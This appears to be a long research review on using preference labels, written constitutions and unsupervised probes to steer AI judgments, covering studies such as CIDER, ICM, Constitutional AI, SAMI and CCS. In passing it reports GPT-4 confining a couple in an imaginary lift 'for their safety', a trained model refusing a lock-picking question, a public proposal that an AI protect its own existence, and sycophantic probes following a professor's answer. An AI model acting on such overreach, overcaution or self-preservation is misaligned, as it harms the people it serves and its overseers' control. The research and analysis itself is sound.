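*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied real choices about privacy by showing 169 people about ten situations each, in which someone passes on private information. Each situation came with nine possible messages, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, from anonymous to fully named. Participants said whether they would be comfortable with each message. Twelve language models then predicted a participant's nine answers in a new situation, given either no history or one to six of that person's past situations. Each past situation contains nine human labels, so a model saw at most 54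 labels from that person.

| Model | No history | 1 situation (9 labels) | 4 situations (36) | 5 situations (45) | 6 situations (54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 65.4% | 71.1% | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 65.7% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.7% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 60.8% | 60.4% |

The first situation raises GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.5 points, the next three by about 1.9 points each, and the last two by about 0.7 each. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, is slightly less accurate with six situations than with four.

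Based on the acceptance rates Guo and colleagues report, always predicting the most common answer for each of the nine types of message would be right about 62.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 does no better than that without a history. With one, it reaches 72.5%, about ten points higher. Qwen3-8B stays below 62.4% even with 54 labels, so its improvement may come from learning how people in general answer.

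A participant's answers in two different situations agreed 64% of the time on average, so copying the answers from one past situation would be almost as accurate as having GPT-5.4 predict from them. Two participants in the same situation agreed 59% of the time, so a person's answers in a different situation are slightly better predictors than another person's answers in the same one.

Guo and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's predictions after six situations with the average answers of other participants. The personal predictions were closer to the truth in 68% of cases and further from it in 28%. This comparison probably makes the personal predictions look better than they are. If 70% of people say yes, predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42. Rounding that average to yes would reduce the error to 0.3, but Guo and colleagues don't mention rounding.

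The labels were more useful when the model could see the situations they referred to. With only the yes and no answers from six past situations, GPT-5.4 reached 65.9%. Adding each message's level of detail and identifiability raised this to 68.7%, and the full text raised it to 72.5%. With one past situation, the full text added less than two points. The answers alone show how permissive someone is, but the text of several situations can also show when that person makes exceptions.

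### When fifty choices add nothing

In a study of preferences between chatbot replies, personal choices brought no gain at all. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, modelled the score that user u gives to a reply y to a prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers a pretrained reward model uses to represent the prompt and reply. V contains a few directions in which replies can be better or worse, w̄ holds the weights that all users share, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. The larger the gap between two replies' scores, the more likely the user is to prefer the higher-scoring one.

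Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and w̄ to the choices of 140 people in a public dataset called Community Alignment. They then kept both fixed and learned only the personal adjustment, δ_u, for each of 60 new users. With δ_u set to zero, so that everyone gets the same predictions, accuracy on the new users was 66.6%. When δ_u was learned from 5, 10, 25 and 50 of each user's choices, accuracy was 65.4%, 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.1%. The personal adjustment didn't improve accuracy with any of these numbers of choices, though the drop with five was about as large as its margin of error.

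Fifty choices is close to the 54 labels that helped GPT-5.4 in the privacy study, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. The content of the questions may explain part of it. Guo and colleagues varied two features on which people disagree, whereas two chatbot replies may differ mainly in ways that most users judge alike. The methods also differ. A language model can read that someone is cautious about medical information and apply this to a new case, but the personal adjustment can only reweight directions learned from other people. If none of those directions matches a new user's taste, more choices won't reveal it.

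To check that their method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues assigned two groups of users in another dataset opposite preferences along a single direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83% with only 15 choices per user. The method can therefore find strong, simple differences, although this test fitted all users together instead of adapting to new ones. They acknowledge that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences that the model represents differently.

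### Two people with the same profile

One situation from the privacy study shows how a profile can leave a choice open. John's friend Michael has been through a family crisis, and John is writing to Emily about it. Emily is competing with Michael for a job.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have to decide what they would send in John's place. They have the same profile: 40 years old, a university degree, and a strong interest in privacy. Anna will share any amount of detail as long as nobody could identify Michael. Ben doesn't mind identifying Michael but thinks the details should stay private. The percentages below show how often real participants accepted each type of message across all situations.

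| | Michael can't be identified | Michael might be identified | Michael is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 74%; both accept | 57%; only Ben accepts | 37%; only Ben accepts |
| Moderately detailed | 68%; only Anna accepts | 51%; both refuse | 33%; both refuse |
| Very detailed | 56%; only Anna accepts | 44%; both refuse | 29%; both refuse |

Anna and Ben disagree about four of the nine messages. A model given only the profile they share has to make the same predictions for both, so it gets at least four of their eighteen answers wrong.

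The question "Would you send a very detailed account that doesn't identify Michael?" is enough to tell the two rules apart, because Anna says yes and Ben says no. If the model has only these two rules to choose between, the answer also settles the other three disputed messages.

As with the question about tea and coffee, the most uncertain message would be the wrong one to ask about. Real participants were most evenly divided over the moderately detailed message that might identify Michael (51% accepted it), but Anna and Ben would both refuse it.

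The question may also be less informative than it seems, because people can answer differently in different situations. All 169 participants changed at least some of their answers from one situation to another, and on average 36% of the answers differed. Ben might be happy to name a friend in a private message but not a patient in an office email. To find out, the model would need his answer to a similar question about a different kind of situation.

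### Why a consistency search may return a stereotype

Suppose Ben uses ICM to label ten situations like this one, 90 messages in total, with his profile as the only anchor. The model then starts with the labels it would predict for anyone who cares about privacy, and it may well predict that such people protect names above all. In Guo and colleagues' data, identifiability affected acceptance about two and a half times as strongly as detail did, so the average participant was more like Anna than Ben.

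The search could then label the first few messages by Anna's rule and the rest to match. If it ends up applying Anna's rule to every message, 40 of Ben's 90 labels are wrong. The score does not show these errors, because the labels fit both the profile and one another. This argument follows from how ICM works, and none of the four studies tests it. Mahbub and colleagues' ICM experiments on conversation styles come closest, but many users can share a style.

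A stereotype can also score higher on mutual predictability than a real person's labels, even if the model has some evidence about that person, because the stereotype is more regular. About a fifth of participants' sets of answers broke the simple pattern in which people become less willing to share as a message gets more detailed, and about a fifth broke the equivalent pattern for identifiability. Such exceptions make a person's labels harder to predict from one another.

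A model's strong expectations can override a person's history even without a search. One participant accepted all nine messages in which a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 had been given six of this participant's past situations, but it predicted nine refusals on the grounds that the coach's professional duty of confidentiality would matter to this person. Guo and colleagues examined 433 cases in which a model got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of them, the participant had accepted every message and the model had predicted nine refusals.

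Having the model infer the profile from past choices may not avoid the problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma to identify personality traits from stated preferences, it was always right about high traits but right at most 40% of the time about low ones. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models less likely to describe users in unflattering terms. A quiet person who likes routine could be profiled as outgoing and adventurous, and the search would then favour labels that fit that profile.

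Individual labels can correct a stereotype if they contradict it and the search has to keep them. The calculation for the poems about the sun applies here, with Anna's rule in place of literary quality and Ben's in place of the sun. If the model predicts labels at 0.9 under Anna's rule and at 0.8 under Ben's, contrary labels again have to make up about 5.4% of the pool, so Ben needs five for his 90 messages. If his answers are less regular and the model predicts them at only 0.7, he needs eleven. Only four in nine messages distinguish the two rules, so if the messages were chosen at random, he would need to label about 11 in the first case and 25 in the second. He could label fewer by choosing messages where he disagrees with a confident prediction based on the profile, provided that they come from several kinds of situation.

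A researcher could test this argument on real people using data from Guo and colleagues' study. Each participant also filled in a questionnaire about their need for privacy, which the models never saw. The researcher could turn those answers into a profile, run ICM once with the profile alone and once with a few of the participant's choices held fixed, and compare both sets of labels with the participant's remaining choices. If the profile alone produced nearly the same labels for everyone with similar questionnaire scores, even though their actual choices differed, ICM would be returning a stereotype.

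## A written constitution in place of labels

A constitution states how to judge answers, whereas a profile describes a person whose judgments the model must infer. Someone who wants a respectful assistant can write "be respectful" once instead of comparing thousands of answers. The model must still interpret this principle for each pair of answers, and different models often interpret it differently.

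### How a principle enters the search

ICM applies a written principle by having the base model label claims about it. The program takes two answers to the same request and writes the claim "response A follows this principle better than response B", with the text of the principle in the prompt. It does this for thousands of pairs, and ICM labels the claims as it would any other comparison. The labels are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

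If the search settles on a reading of the principle that its writer didn't intend, the reward model learns that reading and rewards responses that fit it throughout the assistant's training.

Wen and colleagues propose this procedure for full constitutions, but they report running it with only one sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Most constitutions would be harder. AI researchers have written about helpful, harmless and honest assistants for years, so a recent base model's training data probably contains many explanations of these words, but it would contain no explanations of a rule that a hospital drew up last month.

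### The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment

Wen and colleagues had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, label 5,000 pairs of answers by this sentence. They used the variant of ICM for long texts, in which the model first labels every pair without help instead of beginning with a few random labels. Its reading of the sentence therefore affects all 5,000 labels from the start. When two labels contradict each other, the program keeps the one in which the model is more confident and changes the other.

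The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels, the kind Anthropic uses for its commercial models. They used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They then gave both assistants prompts from RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and compared their answers.

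On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also learned faster, about two and a half times as fast on chat.

The scores came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus. Claude models may judge answers by similar criteria, so an assistant trained to meet one model's criteria could score well with another even if people didn't like its answers. Wen and colleagues report no human ratings of the two assistants.

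Their direct test of the reward models is less exposed to this problem, because RewardBench supplies the correct choice for each pair. The reward model trained on ICM's labels chose correctly 79% of the time, less often on average than its counterpart trained on 5,000 human labels. The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the test, where accuracy reached 66% while most of the other reward models stayed near chance. However, ICM's 5,000 labels beat 512 human labels by 6%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one sentence and 5,000 unlabelled pairs therefore produced a better reward model than 512 human labels did, but a worse one than 5,000 human labels did.

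ICM compared more favourably with human labels when the models were weaker. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels did slightly better than the same number of human labels. Wen and colleagues' blog summary describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku also beat a human-supervised one, and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model rated the resulting assistant higher. Stronger models seem to gain more from good human labels, at least on hard questions.

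The experiment doesn't show how much the search added, because Wen and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels Claude first gave without the search. If that model had done as well, the result would be due mostly to the sentence and very little to ICM.

### Constitutional AI

The proposal builds on Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, an instruction-following model answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revised answers and some helpful ones. In the second phase, this new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges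 which answer in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle. These judgments guide reinforcement learning.

ICM would replace the judge in the second phase of Constitutional AI. That judge considers each pair of responses alone, and He and colleagues point out that it might interpret "harm" as only physical harm in one case and include damage to a reputation in the next. ICM labels each pair in light of the others, which favours using the same interpretation throughout.

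Later projects changed who writes the principles and what developers use them for. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Some proposals contradicted each other, and one would have required an AI to protect its own existence at all costs. In another project, Anthropic used a constitution about weapons of mass destruction to generate training examples for a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

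### Training answers to reveal their constitution

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) describes SAMI, a method that uses no judge during training. SAMI trains a model to write answers from which we can infer which constitution was in the prompt. Mutual information measures how much we can learn about one thing from another, here about the constitution from the answer.

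First, a language model writes principles and their opposites, such as "be harmless" and "be harmful", and the program combines them into several constitutions. The model in training then answers the same query x once under each constitution. Let yⱼ be the answer it writes under constitution cⱼ, and let π(y | x, c) be the probability that it gives to answer y under constitution c. Training maximises the average, over queries and constitutions, of

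½ log [π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yₖ | x, cⱼ)] + ½ log [π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ)].

The first term is high when constitution cⱼ makes its own answer more probable than the other constitutions' answers. The second is high when answer yⱼ is more probable under its own constitution than under the others. Suppose a polite answer has probability 0.004 under "be polite" and 0.001 under "be rude". The mean is 0.0025, so the second logarithm is log(0.004/0.0025) = log 1.6, or about 0.47. It would be zero if the constitution made no difference, and with two constitutions it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

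This objective has the same symmetry as the preference for poems about the sun, so the reverse of the intended behaviour scores equally well. If a model wrote rude answers under "be polite" and polite ones under "be rude", its constitution would be just as easy to infer from its answers. Fränken and colleagues list as a requirement of their method that the model connects principles with the right behaviour at least weakly before training.

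GPT-4 compared the SAMI-trained models' answers with those of other models on 250 queries per test. The table shows how often it chose the SAMI-trained model's answer.

| Task | Model | Writer of the principles | Against its own base version | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, helpfulness queries | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Dialogue, harmlessness queries | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
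| Summaries | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

SAMI clearly improved the base models. SAMI-trained Mistral 7B had mixed results against the instruction-trained version of the same model. With 250 queries the standard error is about three points, so a 54% win rate could easily be chance. On summaries, the SAMI-trained model did no better or somewhat worse. Mixtral won more clearly, but it is a larger model and already had a slight lead before SAMI training.

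The method also worked with principles that were new to the model. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on fifteen principles for summaries, including "talk like a pirate", and held back five others. When the trained model reasoned about the principles before writing, it beat the base model 68% of the time on the training principles and 67% on the new ones. Training has to be short, however, because a model trained for too long may produce gibberish.

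These win rates depend on interpretation. For example, when asked how to pick a lock, the base model explained the tools and steps. The trained model declined on the grounds that picking locks is illegal in most places, and recommended a locksmith. Readers could disagree about which answer is more "helpful and harmless," depending on how much help they would give up to prevent a possible burglary.

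### Two readings of "be respectful"

Suppose a constitution contains only the principle "be respectful", and two people apply it to the same pairs of answers. Clara thinks respecting people means telling them the truth, while David thinks it means sparing their feelings. The last two columns show which answer each would call more respectful.

| Request | Answer A | Answer B | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
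| Feedback on a business plan | A forecast of heavy losses, with reasons | Praise for the idea and a hint about costs | A | B |
| Feedback on a first poem | Praise for two good lines | A list of clichés | B | A |
| Whether a herbal tea cures flu | A plain no, with the evidence | A remark that many people find it soothing | A | B |
| Help with long division | The correct method and a joke about the user's intelligence | The correct method | B | B |

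Both label sets are coherent. Clara's and David's choices on the business plan and the poem each predict their own choice on the tea. Neither of them ever prefers A to B and also B to A, so both sets satisfy ICM's logical rule.

ICM would favour the reading whose labels the base model predicts better, even if the margin is small, as with the rival rules for judging poems. That margin comes from the model's training text and doesn't depend on which reading the writer of the principle intended.

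The writer can correct this with worked examples, which are pairs of answers with the right choice marked. A writer who agrees with Clara could include the business plan example with her label, which would count against David's reading. The long-division example would not help, because Clara and David would label it the same way.

The search could also hide the principle's ambiguity from its writer. If a model judged each pair separately, its labels might sometimes agree with Clara and sometimes with David, and a person checking them could notice that the principle was unclear. ICM tends to remove this inconsistency. Running the search with several base models might reveal the ambiguity, if their labels followed different readings of the principle.

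### How consistently models apply a rule

He and colleagues compare the problem with statutory interpretation, in which courts decide what a law means in a particular case. In one of their examples, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out because longer confinement might do more harm than good. GPT-4 had changed its interpretation of harm under the same law.

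They measured such differences by turning 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into rules and asking five open models whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share exceeded 85% for two rules, one on recognising a right to equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit.

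The set-up may exaggerate the problem for ICM. The original principles were used to choose the better of two answers, whereas the rules require every answer to comply. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, a judge has to decide whether an answer that doesn't mention equality "recognises" a right to it. If the judge compared two such answers instead, neither would have an advantage, and the label would be little evidence of how the model understands the principle.

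Courts use general instructions for reading laws to limit disagreement, and He and colleagues adapted twelve of these for the models. They included keeping to the literal text and following the rule's broader purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models agreed least, or nearly least, without any such instruction. The instructions that helped varied by rule.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One language model edited five rules, and another judged the results under each of the twelve instructions. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average was 0.41, about what one dissenting judgment per conversation would give. A new version about prioritising actions that reduce global risks lowered the average to 0.03.

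Some of this agreement may have come from making a rule less demanding. The original rule on torture and slavery required answers to "discourage and oppose" them, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning them. Almost every answer about a spreadsheet passes the new rule, so the judgments agree without anyone deciding what counts as opposition. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the people who wrote the rule intended.

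Models can also disagree about how to apply a longer document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave. The three models judged 5,000 answers to requests that set two values against each other. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

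In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer acceptable because it contained no false statements. Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Both readings of "accurate" are defensible, as are Clara's and David's readings of "respectful".

### What worked examples change

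The largest reported gains in agreement come from documents that settle many borderline cases in advance. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses separate constitutions for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Each contains required elements, steps for reaching a decision, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long.

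GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether someone intended harassment in 24 of every 1,000 real conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, but in only one of every 1,000 when given the constitution. Between Opus and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study.

These ratios need some caution because harassment is rare. If two models each flag one conversation in a thousand, they can disagree on at most two in a thousand. The constitution excludes cases that the short definition tended to catch, such as insults aimed at an AI or abuse in fiction. The models would therefore flag fewer conversations and disagree less, even if they understood the remaining cases no better. Berlin and Swanda also didn't test the parts of the constitution separately, so the results don't show how much the examples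 contributed.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found that more agreement between models can bring little gain in accuracy. Four models read conditions from the EU's AI Act and from American financial guidance, and decided whether each one could be settled by a fixed check or needed judgment. For instance, a computer can check that a firm kept its records for two years, but not whether a disclosure was adequate. Rhodes then added a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples to the instructions. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell by 31 percentage points for the AI Act and by 20 for the financial guidance.

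With the longer instructions, the models all agreed on 71 conditions where they had previously disagreed. Their shared answer was correct for only 58% of these, compared with 89% of the conditions on which they had agreed without help. The 71 were harder cases, so Rhodes also compared the shared answers with the models' earlier majority vote on the same conditions. That vote had been right 49% of the time, so the instructions had helped somewhat. But a fixed check could settle about 75% of these conditions, so always answering that it could would have been right more often than the models were.

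When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, accuracy on the newly settled conditions rose to 76%, and the instructions settled a partly different group of conditions. The choice of examples therefore mattered, but nothing in the instructions showed which examples would work better. Language models supplied most of the correct answers for this study, and sorting legal conditions is a different task from comparing an assistant's replies, so the accuracies may not carry over to ICM. Still, a writer who adds examples to a constitution would be wise to try more than one set.

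A model may also fail to apply an example to a similar case. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang and colleagues consider this directly comparable to a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which all five OpenAI models they tested refused to write. One could object that the essay would have to make false claims, while the business plan would not. The example could mean "don't moralise about legal products" or "write persuasively for any side".

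Legal theorists know this difficulty from precedent, where judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the view that someone who reasons by analogy must first decide which principle makes best sense of the earlier decision. On this view, examples can't replace principles, because a reader needs some principle to tell which features of an example matter.

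### Short principles or many rulings

The main argument for short principles is that people can read, discuss and change them. A company can rewrite one line of a constitution, but to correct an unwanted pattern in 5,000 labels it would first have to find the pattern. Revising a principle also requires no new human labels, although with ICM it would require a new search, a new reward model and more reinforcement learning. SAMI's results on principles held out of training suggest that a model may sometimes follow a new principle without retraining.

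Even very general principles can be useful. Fränken and colleagues note that a later study of Constitutional AI succeeded with principles as broad as "do what's best for humanity". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says such phrases are so vague they are almost meaningless, but observes that language models seem able to use them to make safer and more helpful decisions. A short principle can work well when most readers would apply it the same way, as with the commonsense moral judgments that ICM labelled accurately.

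The argument for examples is strongest where readers differ and the model's default reading may not match the writer's. For the same reason, labelled examples helped a model predict a country's opinions when the country's name alone did not convey them. But each added ruling makes the constitution longer and harder to inspect. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long document in mind while they label. Three human annotators with the full text disagreed about nonviolent crime in 301 of every 1,000 test conversations, compared with 84 for three language models.

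Berlin and Swanda's own procedure is a compromise in which people start with a written definition, several models apply it to real conversations, and a person rules only where the models disagree. Human effort then goes to cases that the text leaves open. Even after many rulings, 191 disagreements remained. When Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of them, they found that the models often relied on different passages of the same constitution. A person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

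Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Rhodes found such mistakes in the rules for a working credit agent, an AI system that handles loans. One rule forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The rule looks easy to check because the record has a field for consent, but the agent fills in that field itself. When all four models agreed that a fixed check could settle one of the agent's rules, they were wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 3% for the legal texts. A constitution's writers would therefore also need to check some of the pairs on which every model agrees. Even when a principle is clear, a model may still label the answers by a more noticeable feature instead.

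## When the written instruction loses to a more noticeable feature

Canavan and colleagues named the concept "factually correct" in the prompt to sort statements from American politics, but most of their methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. If naming a concept is ever enough, it should be enough here, because people disagree much less about what "factually correct" means than about "respectful", and the phrase is common in any language model's training text. The study extends an older objection to CCS, which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores.

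### A character's opinion in place of the truth

CCS often worked well with very few unlabelled examples and a single prompt, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that truth is a prominent feature. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent, which may have nothing to do with truth.

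In the main example, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processed positive and negative film reviews. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The researchers followed each review with a sentence giving Alice's opinion, which they chose at random, and then the question "What do you think?" CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly. So did two simpler methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which the activations vary most.

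In another version, each prompt ended with the word "Banana" or "Shed", again chosen at random. All three methods did no better than chance on the reviews. PCA and clustering sorted them by the extra word, and a substantial share of the fifty CCS runs did so perfectly.

The distraction can also be subtler. In a task about the topics of short texts, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer, but they still did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic here.

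A short calculation shows why the CCS loss can't prevent this. Take any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and write it as 1 or 0. Let the probe give the Yes version the score p⁺ = h and the No version p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

so every such property reaches the lowest possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this proves only that such scores exist. A linear probe may be unable to produce them, and training may not find them. Which property wins depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and nothing guarantees that it will be truth.

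A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the wanted information. What the unsupervised probes had found instead is less certain. In the film reviews, a probe could match Alice's opinion without representing anyone's beliefs, just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence is the same as the word at the end of the prompt.

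Farquhar and colleagues still expect methods that come after CCS to have this problem. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions as knowledge. They doubt that there will be few enough of these features for a person to list them and pick out the truth. But even with a thousand candidates, about ten yes-no labels would be enough to tell them apart, if each label ruled out half of those remaining. It may be harder to produce a list that includes the truth.

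Farquhar and colleagues also found that, on TruthfulQA, an instruction to read questions literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate with Chinchilla, though the effect was less regular with two other models. They call such details of wording irrelevant and count the result against the methods. But a warning about myths is relevant to truth, so the result is also some evidence that written instructions can change which feature a method finds.

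### Asking for correctness and getting political leaning

Canavan and colleagues tested written instructions more directly with LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in which the labels for correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. They gave the base model Llama 3.1 8B each statement with a claim that the statement was "factually correct" or, in a second version, "politically left-wing". Their methods included a bare instruction, bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, but not ICM, so the results apply to ICM only by inference.

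Labels from every method matched leaning better than correctness when the claim was about leaning, and labels from nearly every method still did when the claim was about correctness.

The second dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from a news site. Here the claim was that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit.

| Concept named in the prompt | What most methods followed | Exception |
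|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Toxicity | Toxicity | None |
| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, about as much as explicitness or more | Bootstrapping |

No method avoided following the more salient feature on both datasets. PCA ensembles count as an exception on LIAR only because their labels didn't match leaning better than they matched correctness, a test that random labels would also pass.

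The methods would probably have found leaning and toxicity with a different instruction too, but a user who tried only the prompts for those features would conclude that the instruction had worked. Testing whether an instruction steers a method requires a prompt that names the less salient concept.

Bootstrapping may fail on LIAR because the examples in the prompt outweigh the instruction. Suppose that after the first round the prompt contains 32 labelled statements, with 24 labels agreeing with leaning and 18 with correctness. If the model treats labels as 90% reliable, these examples favour leaning over correctness by 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1. Correctness would win only if the phrase "factually correct" in the instruction favoured it by more than that. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a moderate first-round bias can grow, since the examples in effect redefine the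 phrase.

### A professor's answer, extra punctuation and a change of tense

Political statements are hard to check, so Canavan and colleagues also used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, on which these methods normally do well. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model judged the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In the sycophancy version, which tests whether a model just agrees with someone's view, the prompt said that the user was unsure but that a professor had given a particular answer.

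| Feature added to one solution | Accuracy of most methods, compared with unmodified problems |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | More than 10 percentage points lower |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

A method that starts at 80% accuracy can lose ten points by following the professor on only a third of the problems. It would be right on half of those and still 80% accurate on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%.

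Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Part of the difference may instead arise because, in ordinary life, a professor's answer is good evidence about a mathematics problem and exclamation marks are not. A model that can't solve the problem therefore has some reason to follow the professor, and the prompt includes no warning that this professor is right only half the time. Adding one would test this explanation, but Canavan and colleagues used only one wording. LIAR is a clearer case of the model following the wrong concept, because the model had to judge the statement itself and no expert offered an opinion.

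A concept can also be hard to find because it barely varies in the data. As the researchers expected, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. If every solution is correct, every Yes version is true and every No version is false, so subtracting the average of each version should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but the researchers were surprised to find that the probes then did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

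### Labels from an easier task

If the instruction isn't enough, human labels might exclude the unwanted feature. Canavan and colleagues assumed that people can't label the hard task reliably but can label an easier one, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tried two ways of using labels from the easier task.

One method adds a few human labels to the CCS loss as a supervised term. On the LIAR dataset, the resulting probe still tracked political leaning even when the prompt specified correctness.

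The second combines 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading PCA components. It weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy statements, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and the weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1].

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance, and a perfect probe gets about 148 times. In an ensemble of 128, one perfect probe would therefore carry 54% of the total weight if all the others were at chance. A probe that ranked the easy statements exactly backwards would get almost no weight, although reversing its scores would make it perfect.

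For comparison, another type of ensemble uses no human labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples.

The ensembles resisted some unwanted features better than single probes did, but not reliably. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues report the LIAR result for PCA ensembles generally. If that includes the ensembles that use no human labels, the easy labels can't explain why PCA ensembles avoided political leaning.

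Two further adjustments to the probes didn't help either. Giving every probe in an ensemble the same spread of scores lowered accuracy on the problems that included the professor's answer. Cluster-norm, which Laurito and colleagues designed to reduce the effect of unwanted features, did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the same problems.

### Why comparing numbers may not exclude politics

Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so their labels can't penalise a probe for using it. To see this, suppose that a probe gives each statement the score

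a × truth + b × leaning.

The table compares a probe that relies mostly on a statement's political leaning with one that relies mostly on its truth. Truth is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Leaning is +1 for left-wing statements, −1 for right-wing ones and 0 for statements about numbers. A probe labels a statement True if its score is positive.

| Political statement | Mostly leaning (a = 1, b = 3) | Mostly truth (a = 3, b = 1) |
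|---|---|---|
| Left-wing and true | +4 | +4 |
| Left-wing and false | +2 | −2 |
| Right-wing and true | −2 | +2 |
| Right-wing and false | −4 | −4 |

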